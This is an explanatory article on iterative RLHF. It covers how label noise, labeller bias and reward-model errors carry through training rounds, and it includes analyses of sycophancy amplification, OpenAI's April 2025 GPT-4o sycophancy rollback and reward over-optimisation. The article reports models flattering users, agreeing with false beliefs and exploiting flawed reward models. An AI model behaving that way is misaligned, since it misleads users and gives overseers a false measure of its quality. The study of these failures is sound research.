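# Iterative RLHF and the quality of the preference signal: how errors in a learned reward carry through successive training rounds

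## The training loop and where errors enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. It suits tasks where good work is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. Nobody has a formula for a funny reply or a useful summary, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers collect many of these preferences, train a second network to predict them, and train the language model to write responses that the second network scores highly. In iterative RLHF (also called iterated or online RLHF), they repeat the cycle, collecting new preferences between responses from the newly trained model.

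People sometimes choose the worse response, and the reward model that predicts their choices also makes mistakes. Since each round builds on the one before, an early mistake can fade, persist or grow, depending on how the training loop works.

### One round

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Before the first round, developers usually fine-tune the model on example responses so that it answers fairly sensibly. The policy then generates two responses to each prompt in a large set, and a labeller marks the better one in each pair.

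To learn from those marks, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to

$$\Pr(\text{labeller prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma(r^*_1 - r^*_2), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the same prompt, r* is a hidden reward attached to each response, higher for better ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the better response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, 88%. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would change none of these figures, so we can't learn from comparisons how good the responses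 are in absolute terms.

Nobody can observe r* directly. Developers therefore train a network, the reward model, to produce scores r under which the recorded choices would have been likely. It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts it two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the weights move accordingly.

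The last step trains the policy to earn high scores, with a brake on how far it can move:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before the round, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the reference policy rarely wrote. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

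This problem has an exact solution. With s = 1/β, the optimisation strength,

$$\pi_{new}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(s \cdot r(x,y)\big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve this formula for r and put the result back into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_new. The first part does not depend on the policy at all, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best available policy is π_new itself.

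Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives a plain answer 80% of the time and a longer one with headings 20% of the time. The reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the long answer 2. The odds of the long answer start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the training round multiplies them by exp(s × 1), where 1 is the difference between the scores. At s = 1 the odds rise to 0.68, and the long answer appears 40% of the time. It appears 83% of the time at s = 3 and 99% of the time at s = 6.

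If the long answer is really no better and the whole one-point gap is a mistake, the arithmetic is the same. In general, an error of size e in the gap between two scores multiplies the odds by exp(s × e), on top of any change that correct scores would have produced. At s = 3, an error of half a point multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

In practice, there are far too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers approximate the solution by training. The classic method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones in small steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO as one approximate optimiser of this objective. The formula gives the policy that training aims for, but an actual run may stop short of it or drift away from it.

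### DPO and best-of-n

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around: if a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley-Terry model and the Z term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. That leaves a loss on the policy alone:

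$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy also serves as the reward model, so no separate network is needed, but errors in the comparisons go directly into the policy.

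*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that β in the DPO loss is the KL coefficient divided by the annotators' noise scale, which is how large a difference in reward has to be before they choose reliably. β therefore combines how hard to optimise with how far to trust the labels. The standard formulation sets the noise scale to 1. If the true figure is 2, a developer who wants a KL coefficient of 0.1 should set β to 0.05, but can't tell this from the loss.

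Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. In the example above, best-of-8 returns the long answer unless all eight draws are plain, which happens with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. It therefore returns the long answer 83% of the time, about the same as optimising at s = 3. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 points has the same effect as a lead of 5 points.

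Researchers often use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to measure how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy. For n = 8, it gives 1.20. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is close to the true KL divergence when n is small compared with the number of responses the policy might plausibly give, and that otherwise the gap can grow without limit. In the two-response example, the formula overestimates the divergence, which is exactly 0.92 to two decimal places and cannot exceed log 5, about 1.61, for any n.

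With more responses to choose from, best-of-n and the exponential solution generally differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports a comparison in which plain best-of-n stayed well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reached about 50. The paper's soft version picks one of the n candidates at random, weighted towards high scores, and its distance from the exponential solution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

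### The next round

Optimisation changes what the policy writes, but the reward model was trained on comparisons of the policy's earlier responses, so its scores for the new ones are extrapolations. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents this mismatch as the problem that repeated rounds address. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 writes new pairs of responses and labellers compare them. Developers then train a reward model on comparisons that cover the current policy's responses, and optimise the policy again.

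"Again" leaves a good deal open. Wolf and colleagues identify three choices that define a scheme, each about what to keep from earlier rounds.

| What to keep | Options | Cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | The latest round's only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample across rounds | Pooling makes reward-model training longer every round |
| Reward model | The latest only; an ensemble of all of them, taking the mean or the lowest score; one model with averaged weights | An ensemble has to run every past model on every response |
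| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model; last round's policy; a blend of last round's starting point and its result | Going back to the original throws away earlier optimisation; continuing from the latest can lock in bad habits and leave too little variety to optimise |

The starting policy matters twice over when it also serves as the reference policy. If the penalty in every round refers to the original model, the exponential formula applies afresh each time, with whatever the reward model now says. If it refers to last round's policy, each round tilts a distribution that earlier rounds have already tilted. Intermediate schemes exist too. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) derives the exact solution for a penalty that mixes the two:

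$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\, \exp\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here π₀ is the original model and π_t is the latest policy. A is the advantage, roughly how much a response's reward exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. Only the original model anchors the round when α = 1, and only the latest policy does when α = 0.

### Where error enters

"Reward" can mean three things in this loop. The true reward is what developers want to increase, such as the soundness of medical advice. Labellers' judgements are evidence about the true reward, but a tired non-specialist may prefer the advice that sounds more confident. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which is a prediction of what labellers would say, and it is the only one of the three that training maximises.

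Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call the ideal reward an "oracular reward". They explain that RLHF assumes a person's objective can be expressed as a numerical score for the model's behaviour, and that a network can approximate that score. They add that the people who evaluate the finished model may not be the people who labelled its training data. Training on a reward that perfectly fits the labellers' choices could therefore still produce a model that disappoints the evaluators.

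Given all this, error can enter a round in four places.

1. The labeller's judgment can be wrong. Some mistakes are slips that favour nothing in particular. Others lean steadily towards a trait such as length or agreement with the user, and these look to the reward model just like a real preference.

2. The reward model can fit the judgments badly even when every one of them is right. It sees a tiny fraction of possible responses and has to guess at the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues blame the combination of scarce feedback and a flexible network for the inaccurate scores that reward models give to unfamiliar inputs.

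3. Optimisation adds something of its own, because it does not sample the reward model's errors evenly. It moves the policy towards high scores, and some scores are high only because they are mistaken. Wolf and colleagues note that reward models have turned out to be poorly calibrated in just this high-scoring region. Pushing too hard on a flawed score is called over-optimisation. PPO can also simply miss the solution it is aiming for.

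4. The policy determines which responses labellers get to compare next. Go back to the example at s = 6, where the long answer appears 99% of the time. If the policy draws both responses in a pair independently, only about one pair in fifty will set the long answer against the plain one. Under the original policy it was roughly one in three. So if the reward model was wrong about those two answers, the next round collects very little evidence that could correct it.

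Experiments seldom include all four places where errors enter. Since nobody can observe the true reward, researchers often replace it with a large "gold" reward model and use that to score a policy trained on smaller proxies. Wolf and colleagues use a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 or 160 million. Their gold model also supplies the comparison labels, so the labeller and the true reward are the same, and a bias in the labeller's judgment cannot show up as an error. Researchers can learn a lot from such simulations about the other three places, but very little about the labeller's errors.

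### Human comparisons in current training

People's comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field grew from RLHF's core methods into a "broader suite of post-training techniques", which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two alternatives to RLHF. Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer automatically, for example against a known solution in mathematics. Rubric rewards come from an AI judge that marks a response against a list of explicit criteria. Automatic checks are reliable, but as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out, they need an outcome that a machine can check. The problems with human annotation and learned reward models therefore remain for open-ended work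 such as creative writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, still describe annotation as expensive and reward models as easy for a policy to exploit, and they find that policies can also exploit rubric judges.

The laboratories' documents are consistent with this account but give little detail. In May 2025, OpenAI described training its ChatGPT models with reward signals "from a variety of sources" and counted five major updates since GPT-4o's launch a year earlier, each with new post-training. Its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists grading during reinforcement learning among the things OpenAI improved for alignment. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic named both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names neither technique in its account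 of training, but Anthropic was still hiring crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Neither card's description of training gives the share of the reward that is based on people's choices.

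## Random errors and systematic bias in human comparisons

Labellers' random mistakes are label noise, and a consistent preference for some trait is systematic bias. Over thousands of comparisons, a reward model can still learn what people like despite the random mistakes. But if labellers tend to favour longer responses, collecting more comparisons only strengthens the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher.

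### What random flips do to the scores

Let p be the chance that a careful labeller prefers response A to response B. Even careful labellers sometimes choose B when the two are close, so p is rarely 0 or 1. Now suppose that with probability ε, whatever the pair contains, the labeller records the opposite of what they meant. A wins on record if the labeller preferred A and recorded it correctly, or preferred B and slipped:

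$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If annotators prefer A to B with probability p = 0.8 and each label is flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons instead of 80%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and B is the log-odds of A's win rate, so it shrinks from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

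Subtracting one half from both sides gives p' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the order reverses.

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. Here the lead falls from 30 percentage points to 18. The random error in a measured percentage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so it takes about (30/18)² ≈ 2.8 times as many to tell A's lead from a coin flip. Estimating p as precisely as before takes 3.8 times as many, because a 68% win rate also varies more between samples than an 80% one.

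Extra data does not restore the original gap, though. Even with unlimited noisy comparisons, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.75, and training at s = 1 would multiply the odds of A over B by 2.1 instead of 4. A developer could correct this for one pair by raising s to 1.84, but that would not work for every pair, since flips shrink large gaps proportionally more. Suppose A leads B by 1.39 and B leads C by 1.39. A then leads C by 2.77 and should win 94% of the time. With 20% flips, A beats C only 76% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.18, while the two smaller gaps now add up to 1.51. No set of scores fits all three win rates, so the reward model can only approximate them.

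Trained reward models show much the same pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly swapped preferred and rejected responses in four public datasets. The reward models' accuracy held up fairly well, but their predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. This happened fastest on LMSYS and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper suggests that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with. HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of very similar responses, which would make people's choices uncertain even if they made no mistakes.

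Error rates can exceed one half, at least in robotics. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's labels contradict the programmed reward 60% and 55% of the time in two simulated robot-control datasets. Random guesses would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the labellers were probably judging by something the programmed reward did not measure.

### Estimating the error rate

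Nobody can observe ε directly, because that would mean knowing what each labeller really preferred. The substitutes that researchers use give very different answers.

One way to estimate random error is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If everyone had a fixed preference and slipped independently each time with probability ε, the two answers would match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% corresponds to ε = 0.2. When people had first called a response only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), a rate that guessing could easily produce in so small a sample.

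Another option is to compare different people's judgments. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test on 209 pairs in which trained in-house annotators and members of the public could choose either response or call a tie. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators still disagreed about the winner on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

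Researchers can also train a model on the labels and count how many differ from its predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
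| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF probably overstates the errors in its comparisons. Pan and colleagues' method works on single responses, and their 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, so each comparison apparently became one "good" response and one "bad" one. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would count as bad, and a poor answer that beat a worse one would count as good. A classifier could reasonably flag both labels as wrong even if the labellers had made no mistakes.

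*RLTHF* (2025) keeps the pairs together and reports a lower figure. Its model's predictions contradicted the labels on 25% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. When the researchers reversed those labels and trained with DPO, the resulting policies beat the starting model more often than policies trained on the original labels did, so the reversals seem to have corrected more labels than they spoiled. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) similarly reports that reversing suspect labels made reward models more accurate.

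### Disagreement without error

Two people can disagree without either making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues classified the causes of a sample of disagreements from each of their two datasets, allowing more than one cause per pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt to 20% and 22%. Factual errors or garbled output contributed to 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long, so people could reasonably disagree because they prefer different lengths.

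If half the labellers prefer one reply and half prefer the other, the recorded win rate is 50%, which is also what random choices would produce on average. The win rate alone therefore can't show whether labellers have strong opposing preferences or no preference. Labellers can also agree perfectly and be wrong if they all believe the same confidently stated mistake.

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 44 cases, a repeated rating differed by at least 15 points, and in 25 of those the researchers judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference. Because the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, they can't be used to estimate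 how common such ratings are overall.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

Developers who know ε can correct for it during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call their version rDPO. It takes the ordinary loss L, which may be the DPO loss or the reward model's, and computes it twice for each pair, once in the recorded order and once reversed:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

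When the reward model scores the truly preferred response two points higher, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. Four in five labels are correct, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

This corrects for flipped labels only on average, and an individual flipped pair pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than it would under plain DPO. The correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a given guarantee takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. This is the same factor of 2.8 at ε = 0.2, and it rises to 25 at ε = 0.4.

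One test of the method, with ε = 0.4, used GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO on the flipped labels reached an average reward of 0.88, and rDPO reached 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels. Label smoothing, a common alternative that adds a share of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, reached only 0.83. With a separate reward model and PPO, the averages were 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss. On HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, rDPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

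All this depends on the strong assumption that every pair has the same chance of a flipped label and that the developer knows that chance. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, which helps when the chance is unknown but not when it varies between pairs. If labellers mislabel 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, a single average rate overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones. The film-review test met the assumption by design, because the researchers added the flips themselves. The flip tests in *PLC-DPO* (2026), a newer label-correction method, also meet it by design, because every training pair has the same chance of a swap, up to 30%.

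Pan and colleagues argue that real error rates vary from item to item, and their method does not assume a uniform rate. It sets aside labels that disagree with those of similar responses. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, it lowered the reward model's mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than wrong ones. That assumption is unlikely to hold under systematic bias. If most labellers favour longer responses, the biased labels are the consistent ones, and the method may discard the few labels that don't share the bias.

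### Why bias does not average out

Suppose labellers judge as if the longer response had b extra points. The log-odds of the longer response winning are then the true score gap plus b. Random flips leave two equally good responses tied at 50%, but a bias of 0.75 points gives the longer one a 68% win rate. The first example had the same win rate, but there A was better by 1.39 points and labellers flipped 20% of their choices. We can't tell the two situations apart from win rates alone, however many comparisons we collect.

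Biased errors can also reverse which answer is preferred, even when few labels are wrong. For example, labellers might truly prefer the longer of two answers 40% of the time, but record one in five of their preferences for the shorter answer as a preference for the longer one, and never make the opposite mistake. The longer answer then wins 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52% of the recorded comparisons, although only 12% of the labels are wrong.

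The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length among the usual sources of error in preference data, along with confidence, which can lead people to prefer a fluent wrong answer. Careless ratings can also be skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

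Part of this link may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. But if the pattern holds, removing careless labellers changes what the reward model learns about harm as well as how precisely it learns it.

### How optimisation spreads a favoured trait

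A biased reward matters because of what training then does with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. Under the exact solution for a round of RLHF, with optimisation strength s, the rate of agreement changes by

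$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{new}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{s r}\big)$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s·r)/Z, and these multipliers average one under the reference policy. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the multipliers of agreeing responses average more than one, which the covariance between agreement and the multiplier measures.

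For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{q\,(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where q is the share of responses that have the trait under the reference policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(s·r) with and without it. The same formula works for length: for the earlier example of the plain and long answers, it gives the same rise from 20% to 40% at s = 1. The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero if the model almost always or almost never shows the trait. A model that firmly knows the facts, whatever the user believes, therefore gives optimisation little to amplify.

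When s is small, exp(s·r) is roughly 1 + s·r, and the change is roughly s·q(1 − q) times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. So under weak optimisation, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

The stronger the optimisation, the more its result depends on the highest scores. Take a variant of the paper's counterexample in which the reference policy agrees with the user half of the time. Every correction scores 1, while agreeing replies score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Corrections score much higher on average, and at s = 1 agreement falls to 48%. At s = 2 it rises to 97%, and nearly all of the agreeing replies are those that score 5. A developer who checked average rewards, or tried a gentle round first, would have expected agreement to fall.

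Best-of-n behaves similarly, with a multiplier that depends on a response's rank among the reference policy's responses.

### From labellers' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation can increase the effect of a reward gap but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for its source in the comparisons. The reward model can learn which group to score higher only from pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting response. B is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response. If data is unlimited and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned score gap for every pair equals its log-odds, so B equals the gap in average reward. If labellers chose agreement over correction 60% of the time on every pair, agreeing responses would score 0.41 points higher.

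Agreement can win most comparisons without producing a learned gap in its favour. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is −0.09 because the heavy losses of the absurd responses outweigh the narrow wins of the rest. B can differ in sign from the learned gap when people's choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07.

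The paper offers two reasons why labellers might lean towards agreement. Agreeing with a user can feel kinder or more supportive, even to a labeller who doesn't share the user's belief. Labellers may also hold the same misconception as the user. The second reason leads to a conjecture, which the paper does not test, that RLHF produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent labellers do.

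Its experiments start one step later, with three existing reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is …") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

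The researchers then applied best-of-n to a separate language model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The best-of-n result supports the claim that the reward gap affects behaviour. The size of the gap is less certain, because the study produced its agreeing and correcting responses by giving the model different instructions. The agreeing responses may have been more encouraging or assertive, and the study did not control for length or tone. It also did not measure the labellers behind the three reward models, so only the theorem supports the link from biased choices to a biased reward.

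### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. It is the policy that results from subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

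$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction, the penalty λ is exactly one point at any optimisation strength s. In the example with the rare high-scoring reply, λ is zero at s = 1 and 1.7 at s = 2, so a developer who changes s also has to recalculate λ.

The penalty requires a detector that can identify when a user has a false belief and when a response endorses it. People often imply their views, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from soft approval. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it can teach the policy to exploit them. Setting a separate λ for every prompt also takes too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared value, which controls only the average. Even a perfect penalty would leave the model as sycophantic as before training. They did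 not test the correction themselves, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By that Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

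In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

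A toy calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief half a point below correction, and user ratings score it one point above. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the average favours agreement once user ratings make up more than a third of the weight, even if neither signal gets worse. User ratings also come from people judging answers to their own prompts, where Shapira and colleagues would expect the strongest lean towards agreement.

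OpenAI's account is credible evidence that user ratings can push a deployed model towards sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison between training with and without the new signal, so we can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also described the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The commentary *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that using thumbs ratings or A/B tests as feedback will inevitably produce sycophancy. One update can't establish that it is inevitable, or show whether such a bias grows over successive rounds.

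The case gives clearer evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small group of users, who seemed to like the model. But the test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions.

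Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That should help when people come to regret the advice they received, but it will help less when a user never finds out that the model agreed with a mistake.

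## Over-optimising an imperfect reward within one round

When a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, the true reward usually rises at first. With further training, it may level off or fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Random errors in the scores make the true gain smaller than the gain in proxy reward, but they don't normally reverse it. Reversals mostly come from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, because its scores for them can be badly wrong.

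### Noise in the scores

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among responses with proxy reward x̂, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{x} = \frac{\hat{x}}{2}$$

A response with a proxy reward of 3 has a true reward of 1.5 on average, because a score that high usually reflects error in the response's favour as well as quality. Best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 2.5 and the true reward by 1.25, whereas a perfect reward model would have raised the true reward by 1.77. Best-of-1000 raises the proxy reward by 4.6 and the true reward by 2.3, compared with a true gain of 3.2 under a perfect model.

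The exact solution for a round of RLHF behaves in much the same way. At optimisation strength s, the true reward rises by s and the proxy reward by 2s, for a KL divergence of s². Without noise, the true reward would also rise by s, but the KL divergence would be only s²/2. For the same KL divergence, noise therefore reduces the gain in true reward by 29%. In both cases the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so that square root is a natural scale for plotting results.

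In this example, more optimisation always raises the true reward, although the gap between the policy's score and its true reward keeps growing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula and note that it cannot explain a fall in the true reward. A fall requires a different kind of noise, such as rare but enormous errors, or a different kind of mistake.

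### Responses outside the training data

Suppose the reward model scores all responses correctly except for one in a thousand, which are of a kind missing from its training data. It scores these responses 10, but their true reward is 0, the policy's average.

| Best-of-n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n = 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| n = 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| n = 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
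| n = 5,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A faulty response seldom turns up in 10 draws, but in 5,000 at least one almost always does, and it gets the highest reward. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem, because this reward model would rank 99.9% of random pairs from the original policy correctly.

The change is usually more gradual in practice. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring answers higher for being longer, even after the extra length stops helping. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

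David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways Goodhart's law can operate. They call selection on noise "regressional" and failure outside the familiar range "extremal". Their "causal" variant covers traits that accompany quality without producing it. For instance, informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the "adversarial" variant, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

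A policy also has to encounter an error before exploiting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against rubric-based rewards with known biases, such as favouring self-praise. In most settings, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one fell or levelled off, but the point at which they diverged varied widely. Two settings showed no exploitation, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the favoured behaviour.

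### Measuring the rise and fall

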